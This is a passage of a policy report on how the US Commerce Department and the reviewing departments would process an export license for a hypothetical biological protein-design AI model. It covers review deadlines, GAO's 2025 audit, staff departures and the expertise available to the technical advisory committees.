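That approach protects exporters from arbitrary refusals, but it also limits the effect of expert advice. Suppose BIS wrote a licensing policy for biological models based only on the recipient's ties to weapons programs. A Defense scientist might show that the recipient could easily retrain the model for a harmful purpose, and the chair could agree and still approve the license. The policy's drafters would need to anticipate reviewers' technical concerns.

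The first biological model to need a license would probably be escalated beyond the ordinary review. Kim lists novel issues and doubts about the parties among the usual reasons for escalation, and says the Advisory Committee tries to guide later cases as well as decide the current one. Its decision on one protein-design model might affect the treatment of many others, including ones with quite different abilities.

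Kim says applicants hear the decision but not the details of what the agencies said. When BIS intends to deny a license, it must tell the applicant its specific reasons, as far as national security allows, and what changes might alter the decision. A company that received only a general reference to biological weapons could not tell whether reviewers had misread its test results. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

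### The protein-design application against the clock

If BIS refers an application to Defense, State and Energy on the ninth day after registering it, the departments must tell BIS by day 19 what other information they need.

Expertise matters most at this point. A well-informed reviewer would ask for details of the training data and planned retraining, and for pathogen-related tests. A reviewer without that background might consider the file complete, and would then base the day 39 recommendation on the company's own tests.

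If a department does ask for more tests, the review clock stops until the company supplies the results, so two months spent testing a model would not count toward the deadline. Executive Order 12981 counts the department's 30 days from when it has all the required information, and lets it ask again if the answers raise new questions.

The rules make no similar allowance for tests that the government runs itself. If CAISI or an Energy laboratory wanted to examine the model, it would have to finish within the department's 30 days unless the company agreed to a delay. Many companies would agree if they thought the alternative was a denial. The evaluators would still need the weights, or secure access to the model, before they could start.

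The time they would need depends on the test. Evaluators have published little about how long capability evaluations of biological models take. Running an existing computer benchmark might take a few days, and tests that involve making the designed proteins would take longer. A study of uplift with trained protein designers would be very unlikely to finish within 30 days, since the laboratory work alone in the trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks.

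The later stages don't make up for time lost earlier in the review. Suppose State and Energy recommend approval, but Defense recommends denial because the laboratory intends to retrain the model on its own virus data. The Operating Committee chair has until day 53 to decide. If the chair approves the license, Defense has five days to get a Senate-confirmed official to sign an appeal. Defense would then need at least two of the other three departments to vote with it at the Advisory Committee, because a tie leaves the chair's decision in place, according to Kim. Each stage allows 11 to 14 days, which is enough time to read a summary of the evidence but hardly enough to produce any. The officials at each stage are also more senior and probably further from the technical work.

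The departments might agree on a license with conditions instead. They could require the university to keep the weights on a secure platform, forbid copies, or make the laboratory report any further training. If BIS classified the weights as technology, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule, the departments would also need to consider which staff the license covers. A license to release technology to an organization normally covers its permanent and regular employees of other nationalities too, unless a condition limits this. A visiting doctoral student working alongside those employees might not be covered.

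BIS can revoke a license without notice, and a license obtained with a false statement is void from the start. Revocation works well for spare parts that the exporter has not yet shipped, but it would do little about a file that the laboratory already had.

### What GAO found in 2025

The timetable assumes that reviewers receive the whole file and that BIS issues the license they agreed to. GAO examined both assumptions in an audit it conducted from February 2024 to June 2025 and published as *Export Controls* (2025). Its auditors analyzed BIS's budgets, staffing and workload from fiscal year 2013 onwards, read the agencies' procedures, and interviewed officials at BIS and the three reviewing departments. They compared their findings with federal standards for workforce planning and information sharing. They did not sample license applications, so the audit shows that certain problems occurred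 but not how often.

The workload grew far faster than the licensing staff. BIS processed 24,782 applications in 2013 and 37,943 in 2023, an increase of 53%. Over roughly the same period, the number of funded positions in Export Administration, the part of BIS that reviews licenses and writes the rules, went from 217 to 218. Applications per position rose from about 114 to 174, though many of these employees do other work, so this ratio is not a caseload. BIS as a whole grew from 403 funded positions to 585. More than half of the new positions went to an office that protects the supply chain for information and communications technology, and most of the rest went to enforcement.

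BIS had last made a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016. The plan was supposed to guide budgets from 2018 to 2022, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not explain what had happened to it because the people involved had left. BIS told GAO that unpredictable funding discouraged it from planning more than a year ahead. In March 2024, BIS produced an assessment that called for more technical experts and enforcement staff, but it did not give GAO the model behind its numbers. GAO left the numbers out of its report because BIS considered them highly preliminary.

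The reviewing departments also had trouble getting information. The regulations require BIS to send them its recommendations and analysis with the application, and to forward on paper anything not in the electronic file. In practice, BIS handled applications in an unclassified system and passed them to the departments through a classified one that Defense runs. It kept its reports on the reliability of foreign recipients on a separate classified site that only a few people at Defense and Energy could access. Energy officials said they did not always know such a report existed, and so might not think to look for it.

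Officials told GAO that they sometimes got around this by recommending denial to start the dispute process, because BIS shared more information with everyone once a case was in dispute. So some of the disagreements that reach the Operating Committee may begin as attempts to get documents, and an outsider who counted denial recommendations would overestimate how often the departments actually opposed an export. For the university's application, a report on who funds the laboratory could be as important as anything in the model's test results, and a reviewer might have to object to the license to see it.

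The departments also complained that BIS changed license conditions after they had agreed to them. Defense identified seven licenses from which it said BIS had removed one or more conditions that the Operating Committee had approved. Defense officials had not heard about this from BIS and discovered it when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new ones.

BIS said that it had removed conditions from five of the seven licenses and had eventually imposed conditions on the other two. It based the removals on a memorandum it had sent the departments in November 2014, meant to keep licenses free of conditions that merely restated the rules. On three of the five licenses, the removed conditions repeated assurances the exporter had already given. On the remaining two, they concerned items or uses outside the application. Defense replied that the memorandum did not allow BIS to act alone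 and called it outdated and confusing.

BIS's explanation is partly reasonable. BIS grants a license in reliance on what the applicant has told it, so a condition that repeats an assurance may add little in law. But for a biological model, most of the useful conditions would look like repetition. The head of the laboratory has already promised not to share the weights. If the departments turned that promise into a condition and BIS struck it out as redundant, the departments would lose the chance to define sharing, and the laboratory would have no reminder of the limit in the license itself.

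BIS told GAO that in 2023 it had agreed to stop removing such conditions and to send the cases to the dispute process instead. GAO doubted this would solve the problem, because the seven licenses had already been through that process. GAO recommended that BIS write a long-term workforce plan, give the reviewing departments access to all relevant information, consult them before changing conditions, and agree with them on written guidance. Commerce accepted all four recommendations, but GAO cannot enforce them, and the staffing and procedures it studied were already changing by the time it published the audit.

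GAO's audit did not assess scientific expertise in biology, or in any other field, at BIS or the reviewing departments, so it provides little information about the knowledge that reviewing a biological model would require. The information problems it found would affect even a department with excellent biologists.

### Departures and delays since early 2025

BIS began pausing many license reviews around February 5, 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). By early March it had resumed processing some applications. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that the former head of the office serving exporters was leaving and that BIS was already short of licensing officers.

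The most detailed account of what followed is a Bloomberg News investigation from April 2026, reprinted by Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Bloomberg checked LinkedIn profiles and the bureau's website for changes among Export Administration's 218 employees, and interviewed people who knew of the departures. It concluded that nearly a fifth had left, including at least 15 licensing officers. Of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration, 10 had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once. Federal personnel data showed a similar 19% fall in staff across BIS since 2024.

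Bloomberg's interviewees also said that senior advisers and engineers had left, but the report does not identify the licensing officers' specialties. Timura and Toussaint (2026), two trade lawyers, write in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that the bureau used to prize technical expertise and has lost officials with decades of experience. They also see an opening for exporters, since new officials may be more willing to rethink old rules. A licensing officer who has seen hundreds of applications from university laboratories learns to recognize an unusual one, and BIS would need years to replace that judgment.

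A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of the employees who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The same person said BIS aimed to add 100 staff by July 2026. Congress had raised the bureau's budget by 23% for fiscal 2026, but Bloomberg reported that most of the new money was for enforcement, so the additional staff might not help much with license reviews.

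Processing has slowed. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 gives an average of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications it processed in calendar 2025, up from 60 days in 2024. If the averages are comparable, most of the slowdown came before the change of administration. BIS calls its pace expeditious and points out that it stayed within the 90-day limit despite a 43-day government shutdown. The average covers only applications that BIS finished processing, so it would leave out an application that had been pending since February 2025.

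Exporters say license reviews are taking longer. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), an August survey by a group representing American companies that trade with China, found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. A majority of the companies said comparable applications used to take one to three months. Only 30% thought BIS largely followed its own procedures and timelines, while 47% said the same of the other agencies involved, such as those at Defense and Energy.

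In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey run from January to March 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, more than half of the respondents said they had lost business because of delays. Some had hired law firms to find out the status of an application, which BIS used to tell them routinely. The survey covered only 31 firms, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026), and companies waiting for a license have an obvious reason to complain. Semiconductor companies were heavily represented, so the results may not reflect the experience of small biotechnology firms.

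The change that most affects expert advice is in who gives final approval to a license. Since 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, according to several of Bloomberg's sources. They said he had a computer system for doing so and his predecessors rarely weighed in on individual applications. One current and two former employees told NPR that he personally screened all applications for fear of making a wrong decision. The current employee could see "no good pattern or analysis" in what Kessler was looking for.

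The person familiar with the bureau agreed that the administration had taken more control over its work but denied that this had caused a backlog. That person attributed part of the fall in processed licenses to the shutdown and a 15% drop in applications. A White House spokesman defended the "nimble and hands-on approach" as an end to rubber-stamping. Kessler told staff in February 2026 that there was no pause in licensing.

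Executive Order 12981 does not provide for a review by the under secretary after the departments have agreed. It does leave final power over licenses with the Secretary of Commerce, who can delegate it, so Kessler may well have the authority. His review is harder to reconcile with the rule that the Operating Committee chair's decision is final unless a department appeals. Neither Bloomberg nor NPR described a case in which Kessler overrode the committee. For the protein-design application, though, his review would add a decision-maker who faces none of the deadlines in the table and has no duty to give the departments his reasons.

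Over the same period, a recipient's absence from the Entity List has become less useful as evidence. BIS added 465 names to the list in 2023. It has added none since October 9, 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). The university in the example is not on the list, but that reassures a reviewer less than it used to if BIS has stopped adding names. Reuters also reported in August 2025 that BIS had not filled vacancies for export control officers in China, who help the bureau check recipients on the ground.

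The formal role of Defense, State and Energy does not seem to have changed. As of March 2026, section 750.4 still included the departments' right of review, their deadlines and their appeals. In Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025), Kristen Krishnamurthy, a trade lawyer who used to work at Commerce, said that the "fundamental structure" of the export control agencies was still the same. BIS's web page on the Operating Committee lists Christopher Williams as chair. According to the page, departments learn of his decision within 14 days "on average", but the regulation sets 14 days as the limit.

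It is harder to establish whether the committees still work as the order intended. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, asked Commerce whether BIS was regularly holding meetings of the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. She requested an answer by August 12. Under the order, a department that objects to a license can contest BIS's decision only through those meetings.

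## Which specialists the reviewing departments can call on

Someone at BIS has to read the protein-design application before the bureau can refer it to Defense, State and Energy. If BIS had listed the model because of biological weapons, that reader would probably be a scientist.

### BIS's chemical and biological staff

The Chemical and Biological Weapons Nonproliferation Controls Division licenses exports that could contribute materially to chemical or biological weapons. According to BIS's *Office overview and responsibilities*, these include pathogens, toxins, chemicals used to make weapons, and some of the equipment and software for producing and testing them. The division's scientists also represent Commerce at meetings of the 42-country Australia Group.

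In April 2024 BIS listed seven people in the division. The director, Richard Duncan, was a biochemist and retired Army colonel. The senior biologist was a veterinarian with a doctorate in pathobiology, the study of how disease develops. One microbiologist had a background in cancer biology, immunology and patents, and another had studied bacterial genomes. The other three were a chemist, an engineer and a policy analyst.

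Staff like these could answer many of the threat-assessment questions about the protein-design model, such as how much laboratory work it would take to turn a design into a weapon. None of the seven profiles mentions machine learning or testing AI models. The genome specialist might learn the subject most easily, because comparing genomes is computational, but that work doesn't involve judging what a retrained model could do.

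The same people also tell exporters which list entry covers an item, normally within 14 days, and help draft regulations and papers for the Australia Group. One of the microbiologists also reviewed foreign investments in US companies. A scientist in the division can therefore help write a list entry and later judge applications under it, which few people elsewhere in the system can do. But their time is limited. In fiscal 2017 BIS approved 1,410 applications in its biological group and 2,588 in its chemical group.

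Much of the division's knowledge has been poorly documented. In *The Export Licensing Process for Chemical and Biological Commodities* (2005), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that licensing officers worked mainly from a 1994 memorandum with an instruction to "characterize the end user" but no explanation of how. The division had written a more detailed guide, but one officer told the inspectors he could not open the file because it was in an old word-processing format. BIS agreed to organize its guidance. The finding is more than 20 years old, but it suggests how much knowledge the bureau could lose when an experienced officer leaves.

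BIS's *Guidelines for preparing export license applications for chemical and biological items*, as they stood in August 2026, give a better idea of what the division is used to reading. BIS asks exporters for the name of the organism and the quantity in vials, weight or volume. It also asks for the recipient's department and laboratory, and the researcher's education, work history and recent publications. It won't accept "for research purposes" as a description of the use.

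The questions about people would suit the foreign university well. But BIS doesn't ask for a model's training data, its test results or the recipient's plans to retrain it, and the guidelines don't cover AI models. BIS also refuses applications that give a value of zero. Academic groups often share models for free, so an exporter might have to invent a price for the file.

The division might not get the application. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS put model weights in category 4 of the control list, which covers computers. If BIS did the same with biological models and controlled them for national security reasons, the application might go to the engineers who license chips. The biologists would then see it only if a colleague showed it to them.

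The April 2024 list may be out of date, given the departures Bloomberg reported. BIS now names Duncan as one of two leaders of the larger office that contains the division, so at least one of the seven seems to have stayed, with wider duties. GAO found that BIS had not worked out what mix of staff it would need, so the bureau has no settled basis for deciding whether to fill its next vacancy with another microbiologist or with someone who can test a model.

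### Defense: a reviewing office and distant laboratories

The Defense Technology Security Administration handles license reviews for Defense. Its purpose is to preserve the US military's technological lead, according to the National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012). For the protein-design model, an office with that purpose would ask whether the university works with its country's armed forces and what those forces could do with better protein design.

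Defense has people elsewhere who know far more biology. Its Chemical and Biological Defense Program develops vaccines, treatments and detectors for troops, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency manages much of that research. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases studies some of the most dangerous viruses and bacteria in high-containment laboratories. A scientist who has spent years trying to get such viruses to grow and spread in animals would be well placed to judge whether a computer design was likely to matter.

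The regulations do not give these scientists a role in reviewing license applications, and they leave Defense to choose whom to consult. The review office could call Fort Detrick about a pathogen and probably has at some point, but this is an inference from the fact that both belong to the same department. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency appears in BIS's guidelines for exporters, but as a possible funder of the recipient's research, and applicants should disclose such funding.

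The Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, calls its official responsible for this field the Assistant Secretary of War for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense. An official performing the duties of a related post led a US delegation to London for talks with British counterparts on countering weapons of mass destruction. Such work would be useful background for judging a biological model, though it is quite different from reading license applications.

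### State and the Shield

At State, the specialists have worked much closer to the license applications. According to a description the department published in the 2000s, one nonproliferation office led its work on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. The same office led State's policy on chemical and biological export controls and chaired the Shield. Someone who dealt with a foreign government about its biological research might therefore have worked in the same office as the person reviewing an export to one of that country's universities.

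In a 2025 reorganization, State merged its nonproliferation bureau into a new Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. That July it also laid off more than 1,300 people across the department. The total doesn't show whether the chemical and biological specialists kept their jobs or still work alongside the license reviewers. As of March 2026, the regulations still listed State as chair of the Shield.

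The 2005 report by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General gives the best account of how the Shield worked. The Shield's members were then working-level officials from State, Commerce, Defense, Energy and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Until March 2004 the group met every three weeks, and some applications reached the 30-day deadline before it could discuss them. Those applications went to the Operating Committee even though the departments did not really disagree. After the chair moved to weekly meetings, the Shield looked at applications 16 to 22 days after referral, which left time to discuss a hard case twice.

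The inspectors also reported that, when reviewing an application, members looked for intelligence reports on the recipient, read its website, checked for earlier licenses and asked whether the item made sense for the stated use. They compared the departments' recommendations and requested an inspection if they needed one. Nearly all of these steps concern the recipient, so a group working this way would examine the university well but might never consider what the model could do.

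The disputes of that period also tended to be about recipients. BIS processed 1,803 chemical and biological applications in fiscal 2003, and 17 went to the Operating Committee. Many of the 17 were for chemicals used by Chinese semiconductor makers, and some agencies feared the chemicals would end up in a weapons program. The chair approved all 17 and no department appealed. The departments knew what the chemicals could do, but with a biological model they might disagree about that as well as about where it would go.

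The CIA supplied much of the information about recipients. BIS sent chemical and biological applications to a CIA nonproliferation center to have the recipients checked. In the inspectors' sample of routine applications, the CIA handled 56 cases and took an average of 23.3 days to answer. It took more than 30 days on 17 of them, which was allowed because the deadline in Executive Order 12981 does not apply to the CIA. Defense, State and Energy answered on time in every case. So information about recipients, the kind the system is best at gathering, could arrive after the departments had made their recommendations.

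None of the agencies was adding up what a recipient had received over time. The Commerce inspectors recommended in 1999 that BIS and the intelligence agencies find a way to do this, and reported in 2005 that nothing had been done. If that is still the case, a reviewer could approve the weights for the university without noticing that it had recently obtained laboratory equipment and pathogen cultures under separate licenses. Licenses that might be harmless individually could together give the laboratory what it needs to make and test the model's designs.

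Specialists outside State's nonproliferation offices may have less influence on license reviews. In a February 2025 audit of firearms exports, GAO recommended that State find a way to include its other bureaus' views when deciding whether to review a Commerce license application. State agreed, but by April 2026 it had not told GAO of any progress. Firearms raise different questions from biological models, but a State official who works on AI policy or global health would depend on the same reviewers to ask for an opinion.

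### Energy and the national laboratories

Energy's review office belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the nuclear arsenal and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Until April 2003, Energy let BIS decide chemical and biological applications without Energy's review. According to the Commerce inspectors, it took back its right to review them after hiring more licensing officers and deciding that it could handle the work.

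The Energy Department's Office of Inspector General reported in 2006 that an NNSA office was coordinating Energy's reviews of nuclear, chemical, biological and missile-related exports, with help from experts at headquarters. Most of Energy's scientists, however, work at the national laboratories. The Inspector General's 1993 report, *Inspection of the Department's Export Licensing Process for Dual-Use and Munitions Commodities*, had warned that Energy might not be getting "the maximum benefit" of the laboratories' abilities when it reviewed exports, and managers generally agreed.

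Energy also had trouble seeing the applications themselves. In March 2005 its Office of Inspector General recommended better access to Commerce's license database and training in how to use it. The office later closed the recommendations because NNSA had found other ways to get the data, according to its follow-up. GAO's 2025 audit found gaps in access at Energy, which suggests that the problem came back in another form.

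The laboratories combine skills that are rarely found together elsewhere. At Lawrence Livermore in California, biologists and computer scientists have built their own protein-design tools. In *Computationally restoring the potency of a clinical antibody against Omicron*, Desautels, Arrildt, Zemla and colleagues (2024) used machine learning and large simulations to redesign a COVID-19 antibody that had lost much of its effect against new variants. They tested selected designs in the laboratory, and the best ones worked against the variants again. The invented company's model does almost the same work, so the Livermore team could tell a reviewer how often such designs succeed and how much they improve with better training data.

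Other laboratories have worked with AI companies, mostly on general chatbots:

- In July 2024 OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a study of how far GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, could help both trained scientists and novices with standard laboratory tasks such as growing cells. The announcement described a plan and gave no results.
- In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up a task force to test AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. Its members came from Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, ten of Energy's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The institute described the task force's job as research and testing and did not mention export licenses.
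- In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had worked with NNSA on a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In early tests the filter was right 96% of the time.

Of the three projects, only the nuclear one came with a published measurement. That isn't surprising, since nuclear weapons are NNSA's main business, and it doesn't show that the agency could test a biological model as well. None of the projects tested whether a specialist protein-design model could help someone make a weapon. The Los Alamos study was more like the trial by Hong and colleagues than like a test of the question a license reviewer would have.

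The laboratories could also have a conflict of interest when they review license applications from developers they have worked with. A laboratory that had helped a company test its model would know the model better than anyone else in government, which would be very useful under a 30-day deadline, but it might also hope for more work from the company. Reviewers would need to know about that relationship before relying on the laboratory's opinion.

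In February 2025 the Department of Energy dismissed hundreds of NNSA employees, then reversed all but 28 of the dismissals within days, according to press reports. The dismissals were agency-wide, and the 28 that stood may not have affected export reviews. But they showed that the department can lose the staff who receive license files more quickly than it can lose laboratory scientists, most of whom work for contractors rather than the federal government.

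### Health and Human Services and Agriculture

HHS and the Department of Agriculture have extensive expertise on pathogens but no standing right to see an application. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS, and an inspection service in Agriculture run the select-agent program, which registers and inspects US laboratories that hold listed pathogens and toxins. Many of these are also on the Commerce Control List. Agriculture's specialists concentrate on animals and plants. They also regulate some biological items that BIS did not control when the Commerce inspectors interviewed them.

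People who inspect these laboratories know how pathogens escape, who usually has access to them and what poor security looks like. That could help in assessing who might copy the model weights once they reached the university. They would know less about the university, since the program covers laboratories in the United States. Their expertise is mainly in handling organisms, so they might be no better than BIS's own microbiologists at judging the weights themselves.

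Neither HHS nor Agriculture seems to have had a regular place in the process. The Shield had no member from either department in 2005, although both departments' inspectors general took part in that year's wider review of chemical and biological licensing. Slides for a 2021 CDC webcast for laboratories, *License Processing for Biological Exports*, list State, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Shield as reviewers. The list does not include Agriculture or HHS, the department CDC belongs to.

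BIS can still refer license applications to other departments "where appropriate" under its *Part 750*, which does not define when that is. The same regulations mention the Justice Department's concern with encryption and with equipment for secretly intercepting communications. BIS has therefore already written one extra department into the rules for a subject that department knows well.

HHS's role after a referral is less clear, but it could probably advise Commerce but not appeal if Commerce ignored its advice. Executive Order 12981 gives the right to dispute a decision only to the departments it names, and guests of the Operating Committee have no vote. The doubt comes from Part 750, which uses "agencies" for every department that receives a referral. Read literally, that would hold HHS to the same deadline as Defense and perhaps let it dispute the decision.

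An outside department can take part in license review without formal membership. The National Research Council reported in 2012 that the government included Homeland Security "informally" in the Operating Committee and the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A 2003 executive order had given the department its only formal role, on the Export Administration Review Board, but the Board had not met in more than 20 years.

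The Council also explained that Homeland Security needed a voice because it might want to send bomb detectors to a foreign airport, while Defense might worry that an enemy would study them and learn to defeat them. The two departments would have the same facts about the detectors but weigh different risks. HHS might be in a similar position on the protein-design model. If the university were working on antibodies for an outbreak that could reach the United States, HHS would be the department most likely to argue that refusing the license also carried a risk. State could make that case, but it might lack the epidemiological expertise to support it.

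HHS has also lost many staff. In March 2025 it announced plans to cut about 10,000 jobs, including about 2,400 at CDC. The CDC figure covers the whole agency, not just the select-agent program, but it makes it harder to assume that CDC has scientists with time to review another department's license applications.

### Who has the knowledge and who gets the file

In the table, "on record" means an official description or published result supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows from the body's work but has not been shown in a license review.

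| Body | Knowledge on record | Knowledge inferred | Route to the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's chemical and biological division | Biological threat assessment; end user and end use | Little capability evaluation or machine-learning engineering | Handles it directly, if BIS controls the model for biological weapons reasons |
| Defense | Military end use, in the review office; biological threat assessment, in the defense program and Army laboratories | Machine-learning engineering, elsewhere in the department | The review office receives it and chooses whom to ask |
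| State | End user and end use; biological weapons policy | Some biological threat assessment; little knowledge of models | Receives it and chairs the Shield |
| Energy | Biological threat assessment and machine-learning engineering, in the laboratories | Capability evaluation of specialist biological models | NNSA receives it and may ask the laboratories |
| CIA | End user and end use | Biological threat assessment | BIS sent chemical and biological applications to it in the early 2000s |
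| HHS | Biological threat assessment | Some capability evaluation, through the 2024 task force | Only if BIS refers it or invites HHS |
| Agriculture | Threat assessment for animal and plant pathogens | Little knowledge of models | Only if BIS refers it |

The table supports an optimistic view of the government's expertise. Together, these bodies cover threat assessment and knowledge of end users several times over, and Energy's laboratories could supply most of the rest. Their staff can hold security clearances, so they could see intelligence about the university that an outside reviewer could not. BIS can ask them for help without a new law. Energy, for example, added staff and returned to biological reviews in 2003 because it decided that the subject mattered, and it did so without any change to the rules.

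The last column is a serious problem for that view. Applications go to licensing officers, policy staff and a few scientists who know pathogens. The people who know how protein-design models behave work at laboratories that receive nothing unless someone asks for their help. A reviewer in Washington who believes the company's test results are complete has no reason to call Livermore. In 1993, Energy's inspectors complained of much the same problem involving scientists who worked on nuclear and military technology, where the department's links between laboratories and licensing should have been strongest.

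Neither view has much direct evidence behind it. Nobody outside the government knows how often reviewers consult the laboratories, Fort Detrick or CDC on biological applications, and a few good informal contacts could make the arrangement work better than it looks on paper. Much would depend on the number of applications. If BIS received three applications for biological models in a year, a licensing officer could call the few experts who understood them. But chemical and biological applications rose 55% in one year, from 1,803 in fiscal 2003 to 2,801 in fiscal 2004. If applications for models grew at that rate, the same few experts at Livermore or Los Alamos would get every call, and they would have 30 days to answer each one while doing their own research.

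## What the technical advisory committees do, and who has sat on them

BIS also gets expertise from its technical advisory committees, which bring outside experts together with officials several times a year. This source doesn't depend on a reviewer knowing which national laboratory to call. In the spring of 2026, the Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee (METAC) had four members who knew a great deal about engineered biology, some of whom had worked directly on the risks of AI. By November, BIS had dropped METAC from its list of committees.

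### The law behind the committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies to most groups of outsiders that give a federal agency collective advice. Each committee needs a written charter, and its meetings must normally be open to the public. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's summary of the law, a committee ends after two years unless the agency it advises renews its charter in time.

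The EAR add their own rules in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730*, which CustomsMobile reproduces in full. Producers of an item that BIS controls, or is considering controlling, for national security reasons can ask Commerce to set up a committee. Commerce must do so if the items are hard to evaluate and a "substantial segment" of the industry wants one. That can mean 30% of US producers, three or more producers with 30% of annual output by value, or 20% of producers with 20% of output.

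Developers of biological models could in theory use this route if BIS proposed to control their products, but the thresholds would fit them badly. Universities and nonprofit institutes give many of the models away, so there is little output to value, and it isn't clear who would count as a producer.

Commerce invites nominations, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints the members, aiming to balance firms of different sizes, regions and product lines. Officials from interested agencies can also be members. Industry members may serve no more than four consecutive years, and anyone who misses four meetings in a row loses the seat. The members elect their own chair.

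Members must also be US citizens, according to BIS's web page *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*, which described six committees in May 2026. This excludes many of the foreign researchers who do much of the work in academic biology. Members are unpaid, and under recent charters BIS does not cover their travel, so a scientist from a small company in California would have to find the money for each trip to Washington.

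BIS's *Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, filed in October 2023, required METAC's members to be able to qualify for a Secret clearance. BIS budgeted $44,394 a year for the committee, including about a third of one employee's time. METAC covered nuclear, chemical and biological materials and the equipment for processing them, so biology got only part of that budget.

Under the supplement, a committee meets at least once every three months unless its chair, after consulting the members, decides that a meeting isn't necessary. BIS must announce each meeting at least 20 days ahead. A BIS employee approves the agenda, attends, and can adjourn the meeting at any time.

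BIS can close all or part of a meeting on certain legal grounds. For a June 2026 meeting, BIS cited the need to protect trade secrets and to avoid revealing planned government action too early. The closed part was to run from 9:30 a.m. until as late as 4:00 p.m.

That meeting was of the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC), which has a stronger legal basis than the others. Congress mandated it in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies and control them where necessary for national security. Its name in the Act is the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, as CustomsMobile's notes to the section show. Congress also exempted it from several parts of the 1972 Act, so it need not meet in public or open its records, and it doesn't expire after two years.

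Congress gave METAC no such protection. An amendment on the House Rules Committee website (2026) would write duties for the committees into the 2018 Act.

### Why METAC would not have seen the application

The company applying to export its protein-design model would not have had to go before METAC, because the supplement and the charters assign the committees to work on classes of items. METAC could advise on technical specifications, whether foreign firms sold equivalent products, licensing procedures, changes to the Commerce Control List and new regulations. Its charter also covered "any other matters" that would help carry out export control policy. An official might conceivably have stretched that phrase to include a single application, but the charter gave members no right to see one.

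ETTAC seems to work in the same way. In its notice for ETTAC's June 2026 meeting, BIS said the closed session would cover changes to the control list and export control policy that the government had not yet decided on.

There are good reasons not to have members review individual applications. The 2018 Act restricts the release of information from license files, and a member might work for the applicant's closest competitor. Also, if a committee meets every three months and a department has 30 days to make its recommendation, only about one review period in three would include a meeting.

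The committees can still affect license decisions through the rules that licensing officials apply. METAC could have advised BIS on how to define a dangerous biological model, or on what reviewers should consider under the licensing policy. Mi-Yong Kim's account of the Operating Committee suggests that the policy matters a great deal, because the committee's chair can overrule a department whose objection has no basis in the regulations. If METAC's members had persuaded BIS to add retraining to the policy, a Defense scientist worried about retraining could have cited that rule.

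Advice on licensing procedures could also have helped. Without seeing any company's file, an expert in protein design could have pointed out which questions about a model are missing from BIS's guidelines for biological applications.

BIS can also consult committee members individually, which may have been the committee's most useful contribution to license decisions. The supplement leaves Commerce free to consult "any person or firm" about any export control matter, so a licensing officer with a hard biological case might call a METAC member for advice, within the limits of confidentiality.

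### From vaccine makers to sequence screeners

BIS's technical advisory committees have covered biological items for at least two decades. BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Private-Sector Members* (2005) shows that a Materials committee, one of METAC's predecessors, covered microorganisms and toxins as well as industrial materials. Its members needed Secret clearances before appointment so that they could see the classified information used in their recommendations.

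The agenda for the Materials committee's meeting in August 2005 had two substantive items, both biological. Ambassador Don Mahley was to brief members on the Biological Weapons Convention and on talks in Geneva about codes of conduct. The committee would then hear about progress in adding the pathogens and toxins on the select-agent list to the Commerce Control List. This was a typical list decision about well-known organisms.

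By 2013 the Materials committee had a Bio Working Group. BIS's *Material Technical Advisory Committee (MTAC)* (2013) includes an attendance list for that February, with members from the drug company Novartis, Merck's vaccine business, the consultancy Avalere Health, and Battelle, a research contractor that does biological work for the government. These organizations ship cultures, run high-containment laboratories or deal with health regulators, so their staff would have known how licensing rules affected shipments of vaccine strains.

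The working group gave no report in the open part of the meeting. Kevin Wolf, then the assistant secretary in charge of export licensing, asked whether its members were involved with the domestic rules on select agents. They replied that theirs was the only advisory group working on the subject. Some members also took part in CDC's rulemaking on select agents. Kimberly Orr, the BIS employee who oversaw the committee, told Wolf that she was often in contact with her counterparts at CDC.

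This answer is some evidence that the committee brought together people who otherwise rarely met. BIS had an informal connection to CDC's pathogen specialists through Orr and the working group.

BIS later combined its committees on materials and on processing equipment into the Materials and Equipment Technical Advisory Committee (METAC). In April 2026, BIS listed 11 METAC members, although the charter allowed 35. It gave only their names and job titles, so the expertise of the four biology members has to be judged from their careers.

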